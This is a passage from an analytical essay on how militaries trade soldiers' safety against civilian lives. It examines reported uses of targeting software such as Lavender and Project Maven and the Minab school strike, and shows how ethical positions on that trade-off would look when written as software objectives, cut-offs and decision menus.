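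Much then depends on how broadly a force defines self-defence. An air force officer who reviewed the strikes of one American task force in Syria told reporters in 2021 that by late 2018 the task force was claiming self-defence for about 80% of them. If that is right, the cut-off applied to only a small share of its strikes. Human Rights Watch found that hurried strikes caused nearly all the civilian deaths from air strikes in Afghanistan, which points to the same weakness.

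### The American numbers

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Pentagon's cut-off, which it called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, was 30. Commanders needed the approval of the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike likely to kill more civilians than that. That July, the general who ran the air war said commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and all had been approved. So the cut-off determined who took responsibility for a strike, but it doesn't seem to have stopped any.

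In the war against Islamic State the number began much lower. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, later recalled that it was zero for a long time. He said it was typically zero for a strike on a low-level enemy commander, but would have been 30 for a strike on Osama bin Laden. Deptula's planners described an even stricter rule for some targets in Syria, which required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. In April 2016 USA Today reported that the Pentagon had loosened the limits and would accept up to ten civilian deaths in some areas.

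These changes followed the value of the target and the urgency of the campaign. None of the reported figures depended on how many American or Iraqi soldiers a strike would save. Such figures may therefore show how many civilian deaths an army will accept to kill a particular enemy, rather than how it weighs the risk to its soldiers against the risk to civilians.

### Lavender and the permission to kill bystanders

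The fullest account of Israel's systems comes from the Israeli magazine +972, which was also Wolf's source for the description of Lavender. In April 2024 it published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a check of several hundred of these cases had found Lavender was right about 90% of the time. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when one of the marked men entered his home.

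| Step | What the software reportedly did | What commanders reportedly decided |
|---|---|---|
| Marking a man | Scored people by their resemblance to known militants | How high a score was enough |
| Checking him | Supplied the name | That confirming he was male, in about 20 seconds, would do |
| Finding him | Sent an alert when he came home | To bomb him there, often with unguided bombs if he was junior |
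| Estimating civilian deaths | Worked from pre-war residents and the share thought to have left | How many deaths to accept |

According to the officers, commanders in the early weeks of the war accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 to kill a senior one. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that the limit rose from one civilian to 15 for each high-level operative. The two accounts differ on which rank the 15 applied to, which matters a great deal because an army faces many more junior enemies than senior ones.

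Public argument has concentrated on the software's error rate, but the permission to kill bystanders could do much more harm. If Lavender was wrong 10% of the time, then in 100 strikes on the homes of men targeted as junior militants, about ten of the targets were not militants. A limit of 15 bystander deaths per strike would have allowed up to 1,500 in those same strikes. Actual deaths may have been far below the limit, but even at two per strike, 200 bystanders would have died. Perfect identification would have spared only those killed in strikes on misidentified men.

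The same limit can be converted into a number of civilian deaths accepted per soldier saved. If, to reuse an invented figure, one junior militant in ten would otherwise kill a soldier, and Israel bombed their homes only to save soldiers, accepting 15 civilian deaths per militant would mean accepting 150 per soldier saved. Israel had other reasons, such as preventing attacks on its own civilians, which lower the figure, but they would have to be very strong to bring it close to Luban's limit of 1.

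The army rejected much of this account. It denied using any AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and described the program in question as a database for comparing intelligence sources. It says that human analysts make the final decisions on targets and that those decisions comply with the law. Some of the disagreement may be about words, since a database that compares sources can also produce a score. How carefully analysts checked each name is a question of fact, but nobody outside the army has the records to settle it. There is more agreement about the limits, since the army later acknowledged that it had changed its rules after 7 October 2023, while maintaining that they were lawful.

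Software still increased the effect of the permission. The Post found that after the army had used up a list of targets compiled over years, it used AI tools to generate new ones, which kept up the pace of the strikes. A limit of 15 does far more harm when a program supplies thousands of names and identifies when each man is with his family than when analysts can find only one junior militant a week.

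### A van near Barisha

On 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm worker named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press in a vehicle with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, most of the American surveillance was pointed at the compound, and human observers missed the vehicle. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven Smart System, detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm.

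Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they had been having fun and eating pumpkin seeds. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the military opened a second review but never released the results.

This looks like a strike to protect soldiers at civilians' expense, though Shabibi doesn't report what the commander was thinking. It's hard to see another reason for hitting an unknown vehicle near a raid. It could have been bringing fighters, and the raiders had little time to find out.

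The software correctly detected a vehicle, but that didn't show who was in it. Without Maven, the van might have driven past unnoticed or, if it had been carrying fighters, surprised the raiders. Better detection therefore made the soldiers safer in case of a real attack, but it also put three farm workers in danger. Software that finds more objects without providing more information about them gives a commander more doubtful cases, and during a raid he is likely to resolve doubt in favour of his own troops.

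### Somalia before and after Maven

The same investigation looks for a pattern across many strikes. Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, when the United States had been fighting the armed group al-Shabaab there for a decade. Airwars, which collects public reports of strikes and the people they harm, compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results.

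| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row is calculated from the first two and can be used to roughly divide the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. Faster targeting could explain the 35, since finding more targets was one of Maven's purposes. Something else, such as worse identification or looser rules, would have to explain the other 19.

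There is good evidence for looser rules as an explanation. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. These changes alone could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike, even without the software.

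The counts have problems too. The two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for all declared or likely American actions since 2007. The new analysis probably includes strikes with weaker evidence of American responsibility, and if those were more common after 2017, including them would exaggerate the rise. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism also gathered much of the data from before 2019, so the recording organisation changed partway through the second period. The official figures are no more reliable. In early 2020, Airwars' count stood at between 71 and 139 civilian deaths, while the US military admitted to two, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020).

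Above all, the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The investigation concludes that this makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role, and it lists several other causes of the rise in harm. It also finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is a fair reply to Palantir's claim to the reporters that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but it doesn't show that Maven failed to help, because harm might have risen even further without it.

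Officials told the journalist Katrina Manson that Maven's first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures aren't specific to Somalia, whose drone footage had supplied the first training data. But Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and Manson writes that the risks of a mistake there weren't as high. The risks were lower for the Pentagon, but a bad detection endangered a Somali family as much as an Iraqi one. When an army tries out new software where mistakes will do the army the least harm, it is also choosing which civilians to put at risk.

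### Was Minab a case of risk transfer?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. They killed 156 people, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), though other counts differ slightly. In May, the head of US Central Command told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. The Pentagon's inquiry was nearly complete for months, and Bloomberg reported in October that officials were withholding the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November (relayed in Crust News: *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). They had still not published it by 26 November.

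Leaked accounts of the underlying mistake are fairly consistent. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed the whole site as military. Satellite images showed that by 2017 the school had separate entrances and walls between it and the base, and by 2018 there was a football pitch. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation which found that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.

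AI's role in the strike is harder to establish. In March, former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people rather than AI. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the compound had probably been on a target list compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. An automated comparison of old and new images might even have caught the error. Officials quoted by The New York Times (2026) also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

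Bloomberg later reported, citing officials involved in the inquiry, that overreliance on AI was among the causes. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

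The accounts from March and September mostly fit together. People made the original error, and software carried it into a fast-moving plan with too few people checking for errors. The remaining conflict is over alerts about old intelligence. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), sources told CNN that the target-development platform did contain such alerts, and that for the sake of "expediency" senior officers ignored repeated warnings to recheck the intelligence. If the sources are right, better software would not have been enough, because the warning was already there.

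A UN fact-finding mission was harsher in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission said the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible" to verify the target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). It rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base next door had hit the school by accident, and concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building and had been reckless about what it was (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*).

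If so, a casualty cut-off could hardly have helped. A casualty estimate counts the civilians near a military target. If the database lists a school as a barracks, the estimate leaves out the children inside, and the strike can meet even a limit of zero civilian casualties. The same is true of a civilian whom Lavender marks by mistake.

None of these accounts suggests that anyone endangered the children to protect American forces. Tomahawks have no crew, and checking a newer photograph would not have endangered any soldiers. In terms of Luban's ratio, the strike added an enormous risk to civilians and removed almost none from soldiers. The speed of the opening attack as a whole may have protected soldiers by destroying enemy weapons before they could be used. But that can't explain this strike, since leaving one doubtful building until the next day would have exposed hardly anyone to danger.

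Checking every target would also have been possible. At ten minutes each, 21 people could have checked 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift. According to Bloomberg, cuts ordered by Pete Hegseth had shrunk Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site. Minab is therefore better evidence of neglect and haste than of how armies weigh the risk to soldiers against the risk to civilians. The strike there harmed civilians greatly with almost no benefit to soldiers, and a decision aid should make such cases the easiest to prevent.

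### What the same technology could do for civilians

The best case for such prevention comes from CNA, the Center for Naval Analyses. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, drew on their organisation's analysis of several thousand real incidents to work out how armies come to harm civilians, and then looked for points where existing techniques could interrupt the process. Besides an alert for civilians passing through, they recommend software that could:

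- compare the images behind a casualty estimate with newer ones, and point out changes such as extra vehicles beside a building
- notice that the vehicle a drone is following is no longer the one it started with
- recognise protective symbols such as the red cross, which Australian forces have already tried in field experiments

The first of these is close to what was needed at Minab, as long as someone also ran it on old entries in the target list. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies, and The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command now uses more AI to verify intelligence.

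Lewis and Ilachinski also apply their proposals to the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, and find that several of the tools might have helped avert it. Commanders had mistaken an aid worker's car for a bomb on its way to the airport, where an attack had killed 13 American troops three days earlier. However, it is easier to choose the right alert after the event. The incident records show where people went wrong, but not how often the software would have raised false alarms in strikes that went well, or whether commanders who feared another bombing would have heeded its alerts.

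Deptula doubts that tools of this kind are useful in a large war, where an air force may face thousands of targets a day and he expects few of the important ones to be among civilians. The first day in Iran is evidence against his view, because the more than 1,000 targets included a school.

A bigger obstacle is that few armies have asked for features that protect civilians. In 2022 Lewis and Ilachinski saw no military seeking equipment because it would spare civilians, and they noted that armies bought precision weapons to hit targets more effectively. Lewis told O'Connor in November 2026 that militaries still rarely request such features and so don't get them. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, said in the same article that armies use the present systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards,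 because then an army can't know whether its tools make things better or worse. The missing records on Somalia are an example.

For a planned strike, most of these alerts would take staff time and perhaps delay the strike, but they would seldom put a soldier in more danger. They could be more dangerous when troops are exposed. At Barisha, Maven had already detected the vehicle, and the software could have shown the commander that detection as a warning that civilians might be passing. If fighters had been inside, the warning could have led to the raiders' deaths. Designers would also have to decide how sure the software must be before it interrupts an attack. Alerts for every unknown vehicle would appear so often that commanders would soon dismiss them. But if the software issued an alert only when it was nearly certain that the people inside were civilians, it probably would not have issued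 one for Barakat and his friends.

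## How would each position be written as an objective?

An objective is the rule software uses to pick the best of several plans. It may be a score to minimise, a limit no plan may exceed, or an order in which to compare plans. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, advise American national security agencies to align a system's behaviour with its technical "encodings of objectives, utilities, and tradeoffs". Someone has to write the trade-off down before anyone can check whether the system follows it. Writing the philosophers' positions as objectives shows that some have consequences their supporters would probably reject.

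### Three ways to clear a house

Suppose fighters in a house are shelling a road that an army uses. Planners have three ways to stop them, all equally likely to work. The figures are invented.

| Plan | Expected soldier deaths | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A: air strike | 0.1 | 6 |
| B: armoured vehicles firing from close by | 0.3 | 2 |
| C: search on foot | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Because the plans are equally effective, they differ only in who is likely to die. The choice then depends entirely on the rule.

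| Rule | Plan selected |
|---|---|
| Fewest soldier deaths | A |
| Fewest civilian deaths | C |
| Fewest deaths in total, with equal weights | B |
| Fewest deaths in total, counting each civilian twice | C |
| Fewest civilian deaths, with at most one expected soldier death | B |
| Fewest soldier deaths, with at most ten expected civilian deaths | A |
| Fewest soldier deaths, with at most five expected civilian deaths | B |

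Choosing A over B saves 0.2 of a soldier on average and kills four more civilians. The risk transfer ratio is four divided by 0.2, or 20, so a commander who prefers A implicitly values one soldier above 20 civilians. The ratio is thus the exchange rate that his choice implies. Choosing B over C saves 1.7 soldiers and kills 1.5 more civilians, which implies a rate of at least 0.88 civilians per soldier.

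If $r$ is the exchange rate, the loss from a plan is

$$L = r \times \text{soldier deaths} + \text{civilian deaths}$$

Plan A has the lowest loss when $r$ is above 20, C when it is below 0.88, and B everywhere in between. So a planner who thinks a soldier is worth ten civilians and one who values soldiers and civilians equally will both choose B. But a planner only has to count a civilian's death as 14% worse than a soldier's to switch from B to C.

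The last two rules in the table use a casualty cut-off. At ten, the cut-off excludes nothing and the software selects A, as it would if civilians did not matter. At five, the cut-off excludes A, and the software selects the remaining plan that is safest for soldiers. A cut-off alone therefore puts soldiers first among the plans it allows. If planners added an air strike expected to kill 0.09 soldiers and nine civilians, the software with a cut-off of ten would select it over A, accepting three more expected civilian deaths to prevent 0.01 expected soldier deaths, a rate of 300 to one. Lowering the cut-off limits this harm, but the rule still gives no weight to civilian deaths below it.

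### Who would accept which rule?

Kasher and Yadlin come closest to the rule of fewest soldier deaths, but only when the civilians are foreign, the state doesn't control the area, and the attack is proportionate. As code, their doctrine would have someone set a limit on civilian harm for each target, and would put soldiers first within that limit. They would also want the army to warn the neighbours before bombing. They might accept B. They approved of the armoured tractor because it put its crew in no more danger than anyone else in a war zone, and they might consider an extra 0.2 deaths just as ordinary. In a district the state controls, they rank civilians above soldiers, which points to C. A tool that followed their doctrine would therefore need two objectives and a switch between them, and setting that switch would affect the tool's advice more than changing any weight.

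Thomas Hurka's moderate partiality towards one's own people leads to B at any plausible strength. A state could count each of its soldiers as equal to fifteen foreigners and still have no reason to bomb the house.

The simplest form of Luban's risk egalitarianism gives equal weight to soldiers and civilians, which allows soldiers to refuse to move from B to C. He thinks a soldier's honour requires more than this, and a limit of one-half would require them to search on foot, as would counting each civilian twice.

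But Luban also wants a ceiling on the danger to each soldier, and the table lacks the information needed to apply it. If two deaths are expected, each soldier's risk of death is 5% in a group of 40 and 20% in a group of ten. Luban thought a 5% chance of death or injury might not be too much to ask. A commander who sees only total deaths can't judge whether C is within that ceiling, so the tool should also display how many soldiers share the danger.

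The example also counts against Luban's expectation that the ratio for fighting from a distance is almost certainly above one, and probably far above it. His reason is that trained soldiers with armour and medics can get close at little extra risk. That is true of the step from A to B but not of the step from B to C, where the remaining civilians are few and the remaining precautions are dangerous. An army that has already taken the easy precautions could face many choices like the one between B and C.

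Walzer's advice fits the rule that minimizes civilian deaths subject to a ceiling on danger to soldiers, set at the most danger he considers acceptable. The answer is B if that ceiling is one expected soldier death and C if it is two. Walzer would probably object to fixing the number in advance.

McMahan's view is the hardest to write as an objective because it needs more information about the people at risk rather than a different weight. The tool would have to separate bystanders from people the army came to rescue, and allow more risk to the second group. If the army's cause is unjust, he thinks no plan that kills civilians is permissible, so the tool would have no permissible plans to rank.

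### Holding fire

All three plans assume that the army attacks. To include the option of leaving the house alone, suppose the fighters would then kill $d$ soldiers on average and no civilians. The rules differ widely in how large $d$ must be before they favour an attack:

- Fewest soldier deaths: above 0.1, using A.
- Equal weights: above 2.3, using B.
- Counting civilians twice: above 3, using C.
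- Fewest civilian deaths with a ceiling of one soldier: above 1, using B.
- Fewest civilian deaths without a ceiling: never.

The last result would hold even if the fighters were about to kill fifty soldiers. Walzer and McMahan both accept that an army with a just cause may sometimes cause unintended civilian deaths, so neither could accept the rule in this form. The rule looked reasonable earlier only because the list of plans included no harmless option.

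Waiting can also do harm beyond soldiers' deaths. The road may carry food to a town, or its loss may prolong the war. To include these effects, planners would have to estimate the lives that depend on the road, and to be fair they would have to include indirect effects on the civilian side too. If deaths that the enemy causes count for less than deaths from the army's own fire, as McMahan's argument implies, $d$ has to be larger before an attack is justified.

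### When the software isn't sure who is there

In the house example, the fighters' identity was certain. Suppose instead that a vehicle is approaching a patrol, and software estimates a probability $p$ that it is hostile. If the vehicle is harmless, attacking it kills $C$ civilians (here $C$ is a number, not the plan). If it is hostile and the patrol doesn't attack, $S$ soldiers die on average. Let $c$ be the weight on one civilian's death and $s$ the weight on one soldier's.

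Attacking has an expected loss of $(1-p)cC$, because it does harm only if the vehicle is harmless. Holding fire has an expected loss of $psS$. Attacking is the lesser loss when $(1-p)cC < psS$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{cC}{cC + sS}$$

With three people in the vehicle and half a soldier's death at stake, the strike threshold under equal weights is 3/3.5, or 86%. If soldiers count five times as much as civilians, the threshold falls to 3/5.5, or 55%, and the army would be wrong in up to nine attacks out of twenty. If civilians count twice as much as soldiers, it rises to 92%.

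The formula omits anyone standing near the vehicle. If an attack would kill an expected $b$ bystanders whether or not the vehicle is hostile, the threshold becomes $c(C+b)/(cC+sS)$. Under equal weights, $b=0.2$ raises it from 86% to 91%, and $b=0.5$ raises it to 100%. At $b=0.5$, even certainty that the vehicle is hostile doesn't justify the attack, because it would be expected to kill as many bystanders as it saves soldiers.

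It also offers only two choices, attacking the vehicle or ignoring it. A patrol may also be able to fire a warning shot, block the road or watch for another minute. If watching adds 0.01 expected soldier deaths and has a good chance of revealing who is in the vehicle, it is better than both attacking and ignoring the vehicle across most of the range of $p$.

### Why the presumption of civilian status is a separate test

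The threshold falls as the number of soldiers in danger rises, and the formula sets no minimum. If the vehicle could kill ten soldiers, equal weights give a threshold of 3/13, or 23%, so the software would recommend destroying a vehicle that was three times as likely to be harmless as hostile.

The law presumes that a person is a civilian unless evidence shows otherwise, and it doesn't permit an objective to count soldiers' safety as part of that evidence. Danger to soldiers can affect how long a patrol must spend checking the person's status, but it doesn't make weak evidence stronger.

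To respect the presumption, the software must first check whether the evidence meets the identification standard, and only then apply the formula, which can raise the required probability that the person is hostile but not lower it. If the presumption were instead a low starting probability that anyone is hostile, it would be just one more number in the calculation, and a large enough $S$ would outweigh it. With an identification standard of 90%, the thresholds above become 90% for equal weights, 90% if soldiers count five times as much, and 92% if civilians count twice as much.

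Schmitt and Schauss may be right that the law sets no single level of certainty for all targets. If so, the required certainty could differ between a lone man and a tank, but it could not fall to 23% on any sensible reading of "doubt".

Even a separate test depends on its inputs. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that an ethical machine must classify people correctly before it can apply any rule to them, which is hardest where fighters wear no uniform. Devitt (2022) notes that the American presumption creates dependence on data sources and automation. A system trained mostly to recognise weapons may be poor at detecting things that would clear a suspect, such as children in the back seat.

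### Sums, limits, orderings and menus

A great advantage of a weighted sum such as $L$ is that it applies the same exchange rate everywhere. Suppose an army can choose from the same three plans in each of two towns, and one commander bombs (A) while the other searches on foot (C). Together they can expect to lose 2.1 soldiers and kill 6.5 civilians. If both had used armoured vehicles (B), they could have expected to lose 0.6 soldiers and kill 4 civilians. Using two different rates therefore adds 1.5 expected soldier deaths and 2.5 expected civilian deaths. It makes only two groups safer, the civilians in the second town and, by a small margin, the soldiers in the first.

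The gain to those civilians matters. Soldiers may have owed them the search if they are bystanders and the people in the first town are not. So this doesn't prove that one rate must cover everyone, but an army should have a reason for using two rates.

Minimizing a weighted sum of deaths can exclude a reasonable compromise. Suppose a plan D has 1.0 expected soldier deaths and 1.5 expected civilian deaths. It has fewer expected civilian deaths than B and fewer expected soldier deaths than C, but no exchange rate makes it best, because it beats B only if $r$ is below 0.71 and beats C only if $r$ is above 1. Minimizing expected civilian deaths with a ceiling of one expected soldier death does select D.

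Limits of this kind also suit the way armies give orders. Under mission command, leaders state their intent and "set the risk threshold" (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026, *Meaningful Human Command*), and subordinates decide for themselves how to carry out the order. But such limits work badly for plans close to the threshold. A ceiling of one expected soldier death rules out a plan with 1.01 expected soldier deaths but allows one with 0.99, even if the first would save a hundred more civilians.

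Under a strict ordering, the decision aid compares plans by expected deaths in one group and considers the other group only to break ties, which almost never occur in practice. If soldiers come first, a plan with 0.1 expected soldier deaths and six civilian deaths beats a plan with 0.101 and none. That implies accepting 6,000 civilian deaths for each soldier death avoided. No casualty estimate is accurate to a thousandth of a death, so the choice would depend on estimation error. Engineers can fix this by treating small differences as ties, but they then have to choose a threshold, which again sets an exchange rate between soldier and civilian deaths.

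The alternative is to leave the choice open and show the commander every undominated plan. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good for both groups and better for one. The aid would leave out a plan with 0.4 soldier deaths and three civilian deaths, because plan B has fewer deaths in both groups. It would show plans A, B, C and D.

Software can find these plans by repeating a search with different limits. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) does this for a civilian problem, in which lowering the risk to a vehicle raises the risk to a pedestrian. The method limits every quantity but one, finds the best plan for the remaining one, repeats this with new limits, and then discards dominated results. In the house example, the software would find the plan with the fewest soldier deaths at each limit on civilian deaths.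 A limit of six gives A, any limit from five down to two gives B, 1.5 gives D, and one gives C.

A menu makes the exchange rates easy to see, especially if the screen prints the difference between neighbouring plans ("A instead of B: four more civilians, 0.2 fewer soldiers"). The designer still influences the choice, since some plan has to be at the top. A menu can also include forbidden plans, so the legal tests must remove them before the commander sees the list. It works badly with many columns. If the software separates deaths from injuries, bystanders from people the army is rescuing, and its own soldiers from partner forces, nearly every plan is best for some group, so few can be eliminated.

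### What published designs count

The best-known design is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin's group demonstrated in simulation in 2009. It was designed for an autonomous weapon, but its parts would also suit a decision aid. Before each attack, the governor checks whether the law or the rules of engagement forbid it, for example because the target is in a cemetery. Then it checks whether an order makes the attack obligatory, since permission isn't enough. Finally, it searches for the combination of weapon and aiming point that does the least harm.

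In one simulated mission, an armed drone finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor rejects aiming points that would damage either building and chooses one that spares both but may kill the people in the taxi. It accepts this because a table sets how much collateral damage is allowed for each level of target importance, from one to five. The group called the table's values purely hypothetical.

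The governor's measure of harm combines damage to buildings with casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly forces, but the algorithm doesn't fix their relative weights. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue that a robot has no claim to self-defence and should value civilian lives above its own existence. But they let it defend human soldiers who are under attack, so the trade-off between soldiers and civilians remains whenever soldiers are with the robot. The limit in the table still depends on the target's importance, which a user could rate higher because the attack would save soldiers.

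Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016) made the fullest attempt to measure the weights, in *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*. Their model compares two plans by scoring how far each violates four principles, multiplying each score by that principle's weight and adding up the results. They searched for the weights that made the model best match the judgements of 86 experts in military affairs and the humanities. Not harming civilians got a weight of 1, military necessity 0.65, proportionality 0.25 and the prospect of success zero.

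The model has no term for the lives of soldiers. Reed and colleagues chose their principles by scoring how often each appeared in four sources, counting the two military ones double (a guide to the law of armed conflict and just war theory). Not harming combatants appeared only in the two general sources, a philosopher's list of duties and a set of principles for medicine, so it scored two out of six, and they required four. If planners gave the model the three ways to clear the house, and scored only the harm to civilians because the plans were equal in other respects, it would choose the search on foot no matter how many soldiers died.

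The weight of 0.65 is also not a reliable measure of the rate at which experts trade necessity against civilian harm. Each of the six scenarios in the survey set one violated principle against another. If the violations in a scenario are equally serious, the model's answer depends only on which of the two weights is larger. Weights of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and zero would then have matched the experts just as well.

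An earlier model by the US Army and the University of Alabama in Huntsville, the "Metric of Evil", added up consequences instead of violations. It was fitted to experts' opinions of real events such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. It gave civilian deaths far more weight than anything else, but the score depended much more on whether there were any than on how many. A model like that would score six expected deaths and two almost the same. When Reed and colleagues refitted it to their own survey, civilian casualties made up 51% of the score and the destruction of friendly utilities about 40%. Soldiers' deaths and all other factors made up the remaining 9% or so.

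*A Value-Based Hierarchy of Objectives for Military Decision-Making* (Nelson, 1991), a thesis for the US Air Force's graduate school, treats soldiers more evenly. Nelson separates friendly combatants, enemy combatants, friendly noncombatants and enemy noncombatants, and suggests that each group may need its own curve showing how many deaths a given military benefit can justify. Unlike a fixed weight, a curve can require a stronger justification for the hundredth death than for the first. Nelson also keeps the intentional killing of noncombatants out of the trade-off. He left the function that would combine the curves for later work, so his design counts both soldiers and civilians but doesn't specify how to weigh them against each other.

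Recent designs differ more in what they count than in their mathematics. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) scores an autonomous weapon's options for both force protection and proportionality, and a higher score for force protection makes the weapon more likely to attack. The method can also derive the weights on these scores automatically. This saves effort, but a property of the data may then set the balance between soldiers and civilians without anyone having judged that balance to be right.

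The other recent work mostly counts only soldiers. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) divides an army among several battles so as to maximise enemy losses. Its alternative objectives include the number of battlefields cleared and the number of the army's own survivors. The three plans for the house are equally effective, so they would tie on the main objective, while the air strike would score best on the survivors objective. None of these objectives has a term for civilians. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) compares plans by criteria such as probability of success, estimated damage rates and reliability, but not civilian deaths. The system is also required to explain its choices to the commander, but that would not add civilian deaths to the criteria.

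On the other side, *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a person and an AI system assessing proportionality together. They weigh the value of disabling an air-defence network without firing at it against the loss of civilian fibre-optic connections. Their assessment includes soldiers' safety only if someone counts it as part of the military advantage. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark for language models, averages the civilian deaths per strike that a model accepts and also records the worst strike in each simulation. Both measures would rank the search on foot above the other two plans, however many soldiers died.

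So a buyer can't assume that a tool with an ethics module protects both soldiers and civilians, or that a tool without one is neutral. The simplest check is to give the tool plans A, B and C and see which one it recommends.

### Errors in the estimates

An objective can favor the wrong option if the casualty estimates are wrong. In the house example, with equal weights, most errors would not change the choice of B over A, because A would be better only if it killed fewer than 2.2 civilians instead of six. But B beats C, the search on foot, by just 0.2 deaths, so C would be better if B killed 2.3 civilians instead of two. A tool that shows only the best option hides this difference, and it could easily report how large an error would change the answer.

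Errors that all run in one direction do more damage. Surveillance often misses people indoors, while an army usually knows how many soldiers it is sending. If the software finds only half of the civilians at risk, the true civilian figures for A, B and C are 12, four and one, and C would cause the fewest total deaths. But the software estimates six, two and 0.5, so it recommends B. Missing half of the civilians has the same effect as counting each civilian at half weight, so a designer could give the two groups equal weights in good faith and still build a system that favours soldiers two to one.

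A small change in an estimate near a cut-off can also reverse the recommendation. A cut-off of five expected deaths rules out the air strike, which has an estimate of six. If a planner assumes that a fifth of the residents have left, the estimate falls to 4.8 and the air strike becomes the recommended plan. Under equal weights, the same assumption doesn't change the recommendation, because B still has the lowest total. A planner who wants the air strike therefore has a much stronger incentive to understate the expected deaths under a cut-off.

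Ranking many plans by estimated deaths favors plans whose estimates are too low. Suppose ten plans would each kill three people, and each estimate is one too high or one too low, at random. The chance that at least one plan has an estimate of two is over 99.9%. The software ranks that plan first and predicts two deaths, but three people die. Adding more plans makes this kind of underestimate more likely, even when the estimates are right on average. An army could correct for this by comparing predictions with results for the plans it carried out.

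A decision aid that shows a commander several options instead of recommending one can still mislead if its model is wrong. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) examines how many defenders a commander needs to protect a valuable unit from a swarm. It finds that an error in modelling losses can distort the whole trade-off curve, leading to decisions that are "systematically optimistic". A commander may trust a smooth curve more than a single figure, though both come from the same model.

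The expected number of deaths also doesn't show how the risk is spread. An even chance of killing one person and a 1% chance of killing fifty in a shelter both come to half an expected death, so every rule in the table treats them as equal. Anyone who thinks the second is worse has to add a limit on the worst plausible outcome.

### Small risks over many strikes

A rule that judges each strike separately can permit almost any total number of civilian deaths. If it bars strikes expected to kill one or more civilians, it still allows a thousand strikes with 0.3 expected deaths each, or 300 expected deaths in total. Such a cut-off also gives planners a reason to divide operations. A limit of five would bar a plan with six expected deaths but allow the same plan split into two strikes with three each.

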